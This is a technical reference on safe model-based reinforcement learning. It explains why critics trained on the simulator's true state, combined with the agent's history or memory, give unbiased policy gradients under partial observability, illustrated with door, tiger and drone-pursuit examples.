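# Training Critics on the True State in Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning

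## The problem: learning to be safe with less information than the trainer has

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, the environment returns a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to make higher rewards more likely. Engineers do much of this training in simulators because training a real robot is slow and expensive, and the robot can damage itself or its surroundings while it learns. A simulator also holds the exact position of every object and hazard, which the training program can read at any step, but the finished agent will have only a camera or a few range sensors.

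Asymmetric actor-critic methods exploit this difference. They train two neural networks together. The actor, or policy, chooses the actions and is deployed after training. The critic predicts how much reward or harm will follow from a given situation, and its predictions guide the actor's training. Because the critic is used only during training, it can take the simulator's facts as input without making the finished agent depend on them. In safe reinforcement learning, where the agent must keep its expected harm under a fixed limit, those facts include the locations of the hazards.

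### What the agent knows

The true state is everything about the environment that determines what happens next, given the action. The standard model of an agent without access to it is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. At each step $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$, and the agent receives only an observation $o_t$, with probability $O(o_t \mid s_t)$. The agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment moves to state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $T(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. One observation can fit many states: a corridor looks the same whether or not a forklift is waiting around the corner. The best action therefore depends, in general, on the history, meaning all observations and actions so far:

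$$h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t).$$

The belief is the probability of each true state given that history, $b_t(s) = \Pr(s_t = s \mid h_t)$. *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan, 2025) describes the belief as a sufficient statistic of the history for optimal control, which means that an agent that knew its belief could discard the history and still act optimally. Real agents rarely have the belief, because computing it exactly requires a known model of the environment and usually takes too much computation. They can't store an ever-growing history either, so they keep a memory $m_t$, a compressed record that they update from the latest action and observation. This memory can be, for example, the hidden state of a recurrent neural network or a sliding window over the last few observations.

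If compression gives two histories with different beliefs the same memory, the policy must treat them alike. This is an instance of aliasing, in which a network receives the same input for two situations that differ in a way that matters. A better memory fixes this kind of aliasing, but no memory can supply a fact that never affected the observations. The example below involves such a fact.

### Reward, cost and the limit

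Safe reinforcement learning adds a second signal. Besides the reward $R(s,a)$ there is a cost $C(s,a)$, for instance 1 for every collision and 0 otherwise. The agent must maximise the first while holding the second at or below a cost limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi \; J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}^\pi\big[R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}^\pi\big[C_0 + \gamma C_1 + \gamma^2 C_2 + \dots\big] \le d.$$

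Here $\pi$ is the policy, $R_t$ and $C_t$ are the reward and the cost at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1. With full observability, this is a constrained Markov decision process, the form used in *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023). With partial observability, $\pi$ may depend only on the history or on a memory of it. *PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) writes the constrained POMDP over beliefs, so the cost of an action becomes its average over the states the agent considers possible, $C_B(b,a) = \sum_s b(s)\,C(s,a)$.

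One could instead subtract a penalty for harm from the reward, but then somebody has to decide beforehand how much reward a collision is worth. A limit fixes the amount of harm and leaves the exchange rate to the training. The usual device is a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$, an adjustable weight that turns excess cost into a penalty on the policy:

$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big).$$

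While the policy exceeds the limit, $\lambda$ grows and the penalty for harm increases; once the policy is under the limit, $\lambda$ can shrink again. Because the limit applies to an average, a policy that meets it may still do serious harm in a particular episode.

### Two doors and a detour

An example made up for this reference shows how hidden information affects such a problem. An agent makes one choice between a left door, a right door and a detour. A hazard lies behind one of the doors, with probability 1/2 for each, and nothing the agent can observe indicates which. Either door gives a reward of 10. The detour gives a reward of 4 and is always safe. The cost limit is 0.1.

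| Action | Reward | Cost if hazard is left | Cost if hazard is right | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left door | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Right door | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Detour | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Let $q$ be the probability that the agent takes either door. Its expected reward is $10q + 4(1-q) = 4 + 6q$ and its expected cost is $0.5q$. The limit requires $0.5q \le 0.1$, so $q$ can be at most 0.2. The best deployable policy therefore takes a door one time in five and the detour otherwise, with an expected reward of 5.2 and an expected cost of 0.1. It has to randomise because always taking the detour earns only 4, and always taking a door breaks the limit.

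An agent that sees the hazard walks through the safe door every time and earns 10 at cost 0. The difference of 4.8 comes from not knowing where the hazard is. No training method can eliminate it, however much the trainer knows, because the deployed agent will still lack that information.

### Where the extra information comes from

Privileged information is data available during training but not at deployment, up to and including the full true state. In the two-door problem it is a single bit. Before the idea was used in reinforcement learning, Vapnik and Vashist (2009) proposed it in *A new learning paradigm* for supervised learning, where a program learns to label examples. Each training example is usually a pair, the input $x$ and its label $y$. Theirs is a triplet $(x, x^*, y)$, where $x^*$ is unavailable when the program labels new cases. *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM* (2023)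 describes their motivating example, in which a rule must use what doctors know before an operation to predict its outcome three months afterward, but the files of past patients also contain measurements from during and after the surgery.

In reinforcement learning, the simulator is the richest source of privileged information, but Lambrechts, Bolland and colleagues (2026), in *Reinformed Dreamer*, also list additional sensors, estimates of the state, and information about future states that becomes available in hindsight. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025) also covers extra sensors, such as those a laboratory can mount for training but the deployed product will lack. The informed POMDP, the formal model of Lambrechts and colleagues, allows for privileged information that falls short of the full state. In this model, the state generates some information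 $i_t$, and the observation $o_t$ is a further, usually poorer, reading of $i_t$. Training data contain both, but only $o_t$ is available at execution.

### Why copying a teacher fails

An obvious way to use the privileged bit is to train a teacher that sees it and let the deployable agent, the student, imitate the teacher's choices. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved what comes out. If $f(s)$ is what the student observes in state $s$, and the student can represent any policy on its observations, then perfect imitation yields

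$$\pi_{\text{student}}(o) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi_{\text{teacher}}(S) \mid f(S) = o\big],$$

where the average runs over the states in the training data. The student reproduces the average of what the teacher does in all the states that look alike.

In the two-door problem, the teacher goes right when the hazard is on the left and left when it is on the right. The student sees the same thing in both cases, so it picks each door half the time. It earns a reward of 10, the same as the teacher, but its expected cost is 0.5, five times the limit. Anyone who looked only at rewards would call this student a success. It never learns the detour, because the teacher never takes it. More demonstrations or a larger network would not help, because the even split is the optimum of the imitation objective.

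Several published examples have the same structure. The closest is the "Poisoned Doors" problem of Weihs and colleagues. One door opens only with a code that the agent must find by trial and error, and gives a reward of 1. Of the other doors, one gives 2 and the rest give −2, and their positions are random in every episode. An agent that doesn't know which door is good does best by working out the code. A privileged teacher goes straight to the good door, and its student opens one of the unlocked doors at random. With four doors in total, the student averages about −0.67. In the tiger problem of *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024), gold worth 10 is behind one door and a tiger worth −100 is behind the other, and the agent may listen before it chooses. The expert knows where the tiger is, so it never listens, and its imitator opens doors at random, averaging −45 before discounting.

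Imitation can fail even when the student has no option to gather information first. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (2025) shows this with a variant that removes the listening action and raises the reward for correctly choosing the left door from 1 to 2. The imitator still chooses each door half the time, for an expected reward of 0.75, while always choosing left would give it an expected reward of 1. The teacher's actions show which door is correct on each occasion but not how much each door is worth, which the student needs to know to choose well without knowing which door is correct.

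*RAIL* (2026) states a precise condition under which imitation works: once the student's observation is known, the teacher's extra observations make no further difference to the teacher's action. Many tasks come close to meeting this condition, but tasks where the teacher steers around hazards that the student can't see violate it by construction.

Continuing with ordinary reinforcement learning after the imitation phase sometimes works well, but Weihs and colleagues argue that in Poisoned Doors it is worse than starting fresh, because the agent must first unlearn its habit and then find the code by chance. A two-door student has a milder version of this problem. It has learned to give the detour a probability near zero, so it rarely samples the one action it needs to discover. Weihs and colleagues' own method has the student imitate the teacher only where it can reproduce the teacher's action,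 and learn from rewards elsewhere. Another line of work constrains the teacher so that the student can safely copy it.

### Giving the state to the critic

The asymmetric critic uses the privileged information without any teacher's actions. To see how, take an actor with memory $m$. Its value and action value are the discounted rewards it can expect from here on,

$$V^\pi(m) = \mathbb{E}^\pi\!\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k} \,\Big|\, m_t = m\right], \qquad Q^\pi(m,a) = \mathbb{E}^\pi\!\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k} \,\Big|\, m_t = m,\, a_t = a\right],$$

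and the advantage $A^\pi(m,a) = Q^\pi(m,a) - V^\pi(m)$ measures how much better action $a$ is than the policy's usual behaviour. Training raises the probability of actions with positive advantage and lowers the others, following the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid m)\, A^\pi(m,a)$, where $\theta$ are the actor's parameters. A critic is a network that estimates these quantities. A cost critic does the same for future cost, and there a negative advantage is the good kind.

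A symmetric critic receives only what the actor receives. An asymmetric critic receives privileged information, and there are three main versions. The state-only critic takes the true state alone, the history-state critic takes the state and the history, and the memory-state critic takes the state and the actor's memory.

Suppose that the actor in the two-door problem currently picks each of its three actions with probability 1/3. Its expected cost is then 1/3 wherever the hazard is. A cost critic with access to the hazard's location gives these advantages:

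| Action | Hazard left | Hazard right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left door | +2/3 | −1/3 | +1/6 |
| Right door | −1/3 | +2/3 | +1/6 |
| Detour | −1/3 | −1/3 | −1/3 |

The critic sharply distinguishes the two states, but the actor can't tell them apart, so over many episodes its updates follow the last column. That column correctly shows that, for an agent that doesn't know where the hazard is, both doors are riskier than average and the detour is safer. Imitation averages the teacher's actions, which never include the detour. This method instead averages scores for the actor's own actions, so the detour has a score as soon as the actor tries it.

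A privileged critic leaves the ceiling at 5.2. Lambrechts and colleagues point out that, in theory, asymmetric and symmetric learning lead to equivalent optimal policies. The expected benefit of the privileged critic is faster learning, but this depends on its inputs, since a critic given only the state can bias the actor's updates when the actor relies on memory.

*Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) brought the method into robotics. The critic received the simulator's full state, while the actor received only camera images with depth. The researchers trained the policies entirely in simulation, with randomised textures, lighting and camera positions, and then ran them on a real robot arm to pick up, push or move a block. The asymmetric version succeeded in all five attempts on each of the three tasks, and the same algorithm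 with images for both networks never succeeded. A policy trained to imitate a full-state expert succeeded in three of five attempts at picking and none at the other two tasks, even with DAgger, a procedure in which the expert supplies corrections for the situations the student itself reaches.

Five attempts per task is a small sample. A more basic objection, raised in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2021), is that the images showed practically the whole workspace, so little information was hidden. The critic's advantage probably came from reading a few coordinates instead of thousands of pixels. For the same reason, the imitator's poor results are weak evidence about hidden information, even though Pinto and colleagues suggest it as a possible cause. The constructed door problems are much better evidence of its effect. Lambrechts, Ernst and Mahajan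 (2024), in *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Methods*, credit asymmetric learning with more impressive later successes in controlling fusion plasma, champion-level drone racing and superhuman play in the racing game Gran Turismo.

### Practising inside a world model

All of this still requires many episodes, and each bad one counts against the safety limit. Model-based methods need fewer because they learn a world model, a neural network that simulates future situations, rewards and costs. The best-known family of these methods is Dreamer. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents its third generation, which handled over 150 tasks with a single configuration. A peer-reviewed version appeared as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025).

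At its core is a recurrent model with a memory $m_t$ and a compact random code $e_t$ for the current input. In slightly adapted notation:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{sequence model:} \quad & m_t = f(m_{t-1}, e_{t-1}, a_{t-1}) \\
\text{encoder:} \quad & e_t \sim q(e_t \mid m_t, o_t) \\
\text{dynamics predictor:} \quad & \hat e_t \sim p(\hat e_t \mid m_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

The pair $(m_t, e_t)$ is the latent state, the internal vector that represents the situation. Other networks use it to predict the reward, whether the episode continues, and the observation itself. Predicting the observation forces the latent state to keep information about what the sensors delivered. The encoder computes the code using the new observation, the dynamics predictor predicts the code without it, and training pulls their outputs closer together.

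Once the dynamics predictor's guess is good enough, the model can run without observations. Dreamer encodes a stored moment of real experience. The actor then chooses an action, the memory advances, and the dynamics predictor supplies the next code. This loop repeats for 16 steps. The process is called imagination, and the actor learns entirely from the trajectories it produces. The real environment mainly supplies new data for the world model, though the critic also trains on recorded experience with a smaller weight.

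Huang and colleagues added a cost predictor and a cost critic in SafeDreamer. For an imagined trajectory of $H$ steps their cost estimate is

$$C^\lambda_t = \hat c_t + \gamma\big((1-\lambda)\,V_C(t+1) + \lambda\, C^\lambda_{t+1}\big), \qquad C^\lambda_H = V_C(H),$$

where $\hat c_t$ is the predicted cost, $V_C$ is the cost critic's output, and $\lambda$ is here a mixing weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to the Lagrange multiplier. The reward estimate has the same form. Everything past the last imagined step enters through the critic alone, and that is a lot. With Hafner and colleagues' discount of 0.997, the first 16 steps carry only about 5 per cent of the total weight in an endless episode. A hazard forty steps away exists for the actor only if the critic has learned about it. Huang and colleagues in fact blame inaccurate critics for the weak results of Lagrangian methods without a world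 model when the cost limit is low.

In both Dreamer and SafeDreamer, the critics receive the same latent state as the actor, so they are symmetric. Giving them the true state is harder than it was for Pinto and colleagues, whose simulator could provide it at every step. No simulator is available during imagination, so the world model must also generate the privileged information. Some designs, including PIGDreamer, therefore train a second world model to do this.

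## Choosing what the critic sees

Before training a world model to generate the true state, designers have to decide what else the critic should receive. The actor's update requires the expected future reward or cost of an action, given the agent's history. A critic with other inputs can still supply this if two conditions hold. First, its value function must be well defined, meaning that the input and the policy together determine a single value for the critic to learn. Second, the policy gradient must stay unbiased, meaning that the critic's values, averaged over everything the history leaves undetermined, must produce the same update as values conditioned on the history alone. Both conditions concern exact values, without the neural network's approximation errors.

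| Critic | Input | Value well defined? | Policy gradient unbiased? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | History, or the actor's memory | Yes for the full history; a compressed memory can give the critic a wrong learning target | Yes for the full history; generally not when the critic bootstraps from a compressed memory |
| State-only | True state | Generally not, if the policy uses the history | Generally not |
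| History-state | True state and history | Yes | Yes |
| Memory-state | True state and the actor's memory | Yes | Yes |

### Without the state

A symmetric critic that took the full history would be correct by construction, but real critics take a compressed memory, which causes problems because of how they learn. Most use temporal-difference learning, which moves the prediction $\hat V(m_t)$ toward the target $r_t + \gamma \hat V(m_{t+1})$, where $r_t$ is the reward just received. This is called bootstrapping because the target includes the critic's own next prediction. Bootstrapping works if the current input contains everything that matters for what follows, but a compressed memory often leaves some of it out. The prediction for $m_{t+1}$ then averages over all the ways of arriving at that memory, including some that could not have started from $m_t$.

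Lambrechts and colleagues show that temporal-difference learning on the memory therefore generally converges to values that differ from the true expected rewards. They also show that the exact advantages for the memory would still give the correct update, at least for the rescaled version known as the natural policy gradient, so the compression causes errors through bootstrapping.

That damage can be large even in a simple problem. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) analyses a control task that can be solved exactly. The policy has no memory, and its main parameter is a gain, which sets how strongly it reacts to what it observes. The critic's features can represent the true value function perfectly, but they are based only on the observations. Training settles on a gain fifteen times too large, and the control cost is 35% higher than that of the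 best memoryless policy.

### The state alone

The true state solves the environment's part of this problem. But future rewards and costs also depend on the agent's actions, which depend on its history.

In an example made up for this reference, a robot stands one metre from a hazard. In 90% of its visits to this state, it has seen the hazard and brakes, at cost 0. In the other 10%, it has not seen the hazard and drives on, at cost 1. The positions and speeds are the same in both cases, so a state-only cost critic receives the same input and can only learn the average cost, 0.1.

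| Case | Share of visits | True expected cost | State-only critic | History-state critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard seen | 90% | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Hazard not seen | 10% | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |

In the dangerous case, 0.1 is a tenfold underestimate, but it exactly equals the average cost over all visits, so comparing mean predicted cost with mean measured cost would not reveal the problem.

The error also affects earlier decisions. Suppose that one step earlier, the robot can check the area with its camera or skip the check. It checks 90% of the time, and a check always reveals the hazard. Both choices lead to the same physical state, so a critic that bootstraps from state values assigns each a future cost of 0.1 and an advantage of zero. The correct advantages are −0.1 for checking and +0.9 for skipping. If checking takes any time that could have earned reward, training will gradually eliminate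 it. As checks become rarer, the state-only estimate rises from 0.1 toward 1, but equally for both choices. A larger Lagrange multiplier doesn't help, because it multiplies an advantage of zero.

Bootstrapping causes the problem here too. *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2019) points out that a baseline, the value that the update subtracts from an action's score, can use the state as input because an action can't influence the state in which the agent takes it. Bootstrapping, by contrast, requires the history. If the robot's training used measured costs until the end of the episode and used the state-only critic only as a baseline, the advantages would correctly be 0 − 0.1 and 1 − 0.1.

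Many algorithms mix measured outcomes with predictions, using a weight $\lambda$ like the one in SafeDreamer's cost estimate. If the collision comes $k$ steps after the decision, and the critic can't tell the two cases apart during those steps, a fraction $\lambda^k$ of the correct signal remains (ignoring the discount). With $\lambda = 0.95$, a typical setting, about half is lost after 14 steps. A state-only critic can therefore work tolerably when harm soon follows the decision that causes it, and still fail when the harm comes much later.

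Baisero and Amato analysed the general case in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*. The value of a state depends on how likely the agent is to take each action there. A policy that acts on its history gives no direct answer, so one has to sum over the histories that could have led to the state:

$$\Pr(a \mid s) = \sum_h \Pr(h \mid s)\,\pi(a \mid h).$$

These histories have different lengths, and each belongs to a particular time step, which the state alone doesn't determine. $\Pr(h \mid s)$ is therefore not well defined, and neither is the state's value. The network still trains without an error message, but its target shifts as the mix of histories in the recent data changes, even if the training uses complete measured returns.

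Adding the time step to the critic's input makes the value well defined, but the critic must then generalise across time steps. Baisero and Amato leave open whether this removes the bias. The braking example shows that it doesn't always, because a robot that has seen the hazard and one that hasn't can reach the same state at the same time step.

*On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) repairs the definition in another way. It weights each history by how often the policy visits it together with the state, counting later visits less. If $\rho(h' \mid s)$ is that weight, the state value always exists, but averaging it over the agent's belief gives

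$$\mathbb{E}_{s \mid h}\big[V^\pi(s)\big] = \sum_s b(s) \sum_{h'} \rho(h' \mid s)\, V^\pi(h', s),$$

while the actor's update needs $V^\pi(h) = \sum_s b(s)\, V^\pi(h, s)$. The inner sum replaces the agent's own history $h$ with every history $h'$ that reaches the same state. To prove that the two can differ, Baisero and Amato consider two histories that leave the agent with the same belief but make it act differently. The true values of these histories generally differ. The average of the state values depends only on the belief, so it is the same for both and must be wrong for at least one.

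The size of a state-only critic's error depends on the task. *On Centralized Critics* works through a version of the tiger problem in which two agents each listen twice and then open the door that seems safer. The state value of a round of listening is −18.175, wherever the tiger is. Suppose both agents have already heard the tiger on the left twice. One more round of listening gives a reward of −2, and they then open the right-hand door for an average reward of 19.93, but the state-only critic still values that round at −18.175.

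Baisero and Amato give a much milder example, in which the policy repeats its latest observation as its action. One state always produces the observation "good", the other does so half the time, and the agent earns 1 for every "good" action. After a first "good" observation, the average of the state values is $5/(6(1-\gamma))$ and the true value is $(6-\gamma)/(6(1-\gamma))$. The difference is 1/6 for any discount factor, because the state-only critic leaves out the latest observation, which guarantees the next reward.

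### State and history together

The history-state critic predicts $V^\pi(h, s)$, the expected discounted reward given both the history and the true state. The history determines how the agent will behave from now on, and the state determines how the environment will respond. The history's length also fixes the time step, so the value is well defined. Averaging over the states that the history leaves possible gives back the history's values:

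$$V^\pi(h) = \sum_s b(s)\, V^\pi(h, s), \qquad Q^\pi(h, a) = \sum_s b(s)\, Q^\pi(h, s, a).$$

This is the ordinary rule for averages: the expected reward given the history equals the expected reward given history and state, averaged over the states. From it Baisero and Amato derive the gradient identity. Let $g_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$, the direction of parameter change that makes the chosen action more likely. Then

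$$
\begin{aligned}
\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta) &= \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t g_t\, Q^\pi(h_t, a_t)\Big] \\
&= \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t g_t\, Q^\pi(h_t, s_t, a_t)\Big].
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line is the standard policy gradient. To derive the second, we fix the history and the action, so the factor $g_t$ is the same for every state. The actor chose $a_t$ from the history alone, so the action adds no information about the current state, and the states still have probabilities $b(s)$. Averaging $Q^\pi(h_t, s_t, a_t)$ with those probabilities gives $Q^\pi(h_t, a_t)$. Subtracting $V^\pi(h_t, s_t)$ as a baseline doesn't change the expected update. The argument also holds with costs in place of rewards, and therefore for the Lagrangian. Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, extend the argument to any privileged signal that depends on the state.

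Baisero and Amato conjecture that the state helps the critic as a feature. Because the state is a sample from the belief, it would make the history easier for the network to summarise. If so, any other state drawn from the belief would in theory work just as well. They reject the explanation that the state makes the critic's values more informative, because the gradient theorem uses the history's value and no other value is more correct. Sampling the state also adds some noise to single updates, but this noise shrinks as the agent becomes more certain of the state.

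Their experiments covered eight navigation tasks in which the agent must gather or remember information, with 20 runs for each configuration. The state-only critic performed about as well as the best method on one task. It failed completely on four others, slowly reached an inferior policy on two, and started well on the last before its performance collapsed. The history-state critic was the best or among the best on all eight.

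The clearest contrast came from the two versions of the Heaven-Hell task. The agent stands at a fork with one exit worth +1 and another worth −1, and it must visit a priest elsewhere in the maze to learn which is which. The simulator's state contains the agent's position and the position of the good exit, but no record of the visit. The state-only critic therefore gave the same value at the fork whether or not the agent had visited the priest. The history-state critic learned to value the informed agent more highly, which rewards the detour to the priest. No other critic, not even the symmetric one, led to a solution of either version.

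### Reusing the actor's memory

A practical history-state critic needs its own recurrent network, in addition to the actor's, to compress the history. This second network adds computation and is hard to train, because it must learn from the critic's prediction errors alone to predict the behaviour of an actor whose memory it can't access.

Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion*, remove the second network and give the critic the actor's memory $m_t$ along with the true state. The combination itself is older. *Credit Assignment Techniques* had suggested critics of this form in 2019, and Lambrechts and colleagues had used one in their theoretical analysis. Louette and colleagues prove that its values equal those of the history-state critic for every state and history that can occur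 together:

$$V^\pi(s_t, m_t) = V^\pi(s_t, h_t), \qquad Q^\pi(s_t, m_t, a_t) = Q^\pi(s_t, h_t, a_t).$$

The proof follows the episode one step at a time. The actor chooses $a_t$ from $m_t$. The environment produces $s_{t+1}$ from $s_t$ and $a_t$, and then $o_{t+1}$ from $s_{t+1}$. The actor computes $m_{t+1}$ from $m_t$, $a_t$ and $o_{t+1}$. Given $s_t$ and $m_t$, none of these steps depends on the rest of the history. Repeating the argument for every later step shows that the expected rewards and costs are the same with or without the rest of the history. The advantages are therefore the same too, and the gradient identity still holds.

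A lossy memory is sufficient because it only has to predict the actor's behaviour, and the actor can't act on something that its memory has lost. The critic still needs the true state because the memory can't predict the environment. In the braking example, the memory "no hazard seen" is the same in an empty corridor as it is one metre from a hazard. A critic with only this memory would average over both situations, and bootstrapping from it would bring back the problems of the symmetric critic. A state-only critic can't predict the collision either, because its input includes the hazard but not the fact that the robot hasn't noticed it.

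The proof also requires the true state to include everything relevant. If the environment contains another learning agent with its own memory, that memory influences what happens next, and Louette and colleagues note that their construction doesn't directly cover this case. A related choice of critic inputs arises in world-model methods such as PIGDreamer, where learned latent states take the place of the true state.

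The two networks now share the memory, so the critic's training could alter it. A stop-gradient prevents this by treating $m_t$ as a fixed input to the critic, so the critic's prediction error changes only its own parameters and the policy gradient alone trains the memory. Without the stop-gradient, the critic's error would reshape the memory to make values easier to predict, and Louette and colleagues cite earlier work in which such interference destabilised training. The stop-gradient doesn't affect the theory, because the equality holds for any memory the actor has. In practice, though, the critic's error might have helped the actor learn what to remember. *Credit Assignment Techniques* suggests one way to keep some of that help, using the privileged value $V(s_t, m_t)$ as a less noisy training target for a second critic that receives only the memory and whose error also trains it.

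### Four critics in a drone chase

Louette and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated chase between two small quadrotors. The pursuer has ten seconds to get within 20 centimetres of the evader in a 5 by 4 by 2 metre box. The pursuer receives a 64 by 64 depth image, a mask of the same size that marks the evader's pixels, and its own previous action. The evader follows one of four fixed behaviours, ranging from hovering in place to reacting to the pursuer. One arena is open, and the other has an opaque wall with a gap, behind which the evader can disappear.

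All four critics received a privileged state of 64 numbers, including the motion of both drones, their relative position and the evader's current behaviour. One critic received only this state. The observation-state critic also received the current observation and the previous action. The other two were the history-state and memory-state critics. Each critic trained with 20 random seeds in each arena, for 51.2 million steps per run. The experiment had no symmetric critic, so it can't show how much the privileged state helped.

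In the open arena, the state-only critic matched the memory-state critic. In the wall arena, where theory predicted the largest gap, it trailed only slightly. The memory-state critic learned faster than the history-state critic in both arenas and reached at least the same final return. In the open arena, the history-state critic levelled off at a lower return and varied much more between seeds. Since the exact values of these two critics are equal, the gap must come from the difficulty of learning them, and the researchers attribute it to the second recurrent network.

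The state-only critic probably did well here, unlike in Heaven-Hell, because the drones' relative position largely reveals whether the evader is in the camera's view. The state therefore contains most of the pursuer's current information and lacks only its memory of an evader that has gone out of view. The mixing weight of 0.95 may also have helped, since it keeps at least half of the correct signal for about half a second of flight.

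The observation-state critic's failure is harder to explain. It did not learn in either arena, and its pursuer left the box in almost every episode. Louette and colleagues take this as confirmation that memory matters. But this critic received everything that the state-only critic did, which learned well, so it seems more likely that the added inputs made training harder than that the critic lacked information.

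None of the critics made the pursuer safe. In the wall arena, about 35 to 40% of episodes ended in wall collisions with each of the three critics that learned. The reward included a crash penalty of 10, equal to the capture bonus, but the researchers used no cost limit or cost critic. They conclude that avoiding the wall is hard whichever form of the history the critic receives.

### When the state alone is enough

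A state-only critic is good enough when the true state alone is enough to predict what the policy will do. Baisero and Amato prove that its values are well defined and unbiased if the policy reacts only to the current observation and each observation corresponds to exactly one state. The unobstructed camera images of Pinto and colleagues come close to meeting these conditions. Ebi and colleagues mention a looser condition, that the history reveals the state with certainty, but the policy must then also act the same way whenever it is in the same state. Small departures from these conditions are often harmless, as in the open arena, and a state-only critic is easier to train.

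Training the critic on the true state hides risk when the same physical situation is safe or dangerous depending on what the agent has noticed. This is common in safety tasks, where a hazard may have passed out of view or the agent may have skipped a check. A good reward curve is weak evidence that the problem is absent, because rare failures hardly change the average return.

A more direct test uses recorded episodes to compare the costs that followed visits to nearly the same true state, grouped by whether the hazard had been in the agent's view. For the braking robot, the two costs would be 0 and 1. If the costs differ clearly, the critic needs some of the agent's history. A hand-made feature, such as the time since the hazard was last in view, can be sufficient, and *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that critics with well-chosen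 features of state and history can perform best. But such a feature captures only the dependence its designer thought of. If the actor is recurrent, the memory-state critic avoids this guesswork but needs a wider input layer. It is therefore the sensible default for a cost critic, although the direct evidence for it so far comes from a single simulated task.

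## How much the true state improves value estimates, and which signals to provide

A memory-state critic learns towards the right values, but not necessarily quickly. To study how quickly it learns, Lambrechts and colleagues started from Cayci, He and Srikant's 2024 upper bound on the error of a symmetric critic after a given number of updates. They corrected small mistakes in its proof and derived the matching bound for an asymmetric critic that takes the state and the memory. The main difference between the two bounds is a term that comes from aliasing in the memory.

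### Two error bounds

The analysis covers a simple kind of critic, which multiplies fixed features of its input by learned weights $\beta$ and adds up the results. The asymmetric critic predicts $\hat Q(s,m,a) = \langle \beta, \phi(s,m,a)\rangle$, and the symmetric critic does the same with features of $m$ and $a$ only. A fixed rule updates the memory, for instance by keeping the last few observations. For each of $K$ updates, the algorithm runs the policy for $n$ steps, adds up the discounted rewards and bootstraps from the critic's prediction for the situation it has reached. The bounds are

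$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{asymmetric error} &\le \varepsilon_{\text{td}} + \varepsilon_{\text{app}} + \varepsilon_{\text{shift}}, \\
\text{symmetric error} &\le \varepsilon_{\text{td}} + \varepsilon_{\text{app}} + \varepsilon_{\text{shift}} + \varepsilon_{\text{alias}},
\end{aligned}
$$

where the error is the root-mean-square distance between learned and true action values over the situations that the policy visits.

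| Term | Where it comes from | Asymmetric critic | Symmetric critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon_{\text{td}}$ | Finite number of updates | Shrinks as $K^{-1/4}$ | Same formula |
| $\varepsilon_{\text{app}}$ | Even the best weights miss the true values | Distance to $Q(s,m,a)$ | Distance to $Q(m,a)$ |
| $\varepsilon_{\text{shift}}$ | The critic bootstraps from situations $n$ steps later, which have a different distribution | Same formula, over states and memories | Same formula, over memories |
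| $\varepsilon_{\text{alias}}$ | The memory has lost information about the state | 0 | Positive unless the memory preserves the belief |

The approximation error can be larger for the asymmetric critic, which has to fit a function of more variables.

The aliasing term measures how far the belief $b$ differs from $\hat b$, the probability of each state given only the memory. The gap between them is half the sum of the absolute differences. If the history makes it 90% likely that a hazard is ahead and the memory only 50%, the gap is 0.4. Let $\Delta_k$ be the gap after $kn$ steps, and let $d$ be the distribution of memories that the policy visits. Then

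$$
D(m) = \mathbb{E}^\pi\big[\Delta_0 + \gamma^{n}\Delta_1 + \gamma^{2n}\Delta_2 + \dots \,\big|\, m_0 = m\big], \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{alias}} = \frac{2\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{m \sim d}\big[D(m)^2\big]}}{1-\gamma}.
$$

$D(m)$ is the sum of the gaps that follow a memory $m$, with less weight on later ones. The square-root term averages this sum over memories. For the asymmetric critic the term is zero, because the state and the memory together are enough to predict what follows.

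Lambrechts and colleagues illustrate the bias with another version of the tiger problem. The agent stands at either a left door with a treasure behind it or a right door with a tiger behind it, and it can see which door it is at. Both rooms are dark, and the agent can never leave once it enters one. The treasure room gives a reward of 1 per step. The memory holds only the latest observation, and the policy always enters. With a discount of 0.9, the left door is worth 9 and the right door is worth 0. A symmetric critic that bootstraps after one step values darkness at 5, the average value of the two rooms, so it values both doors at 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. An asymmetric critic can tell the two dark rooms apart, so it values both doors correctly. If the tiger room instead had a cost of 1 per step, a symmetric cost critic would assign the same risk of 4.5 to the safe door and the dangerous one.

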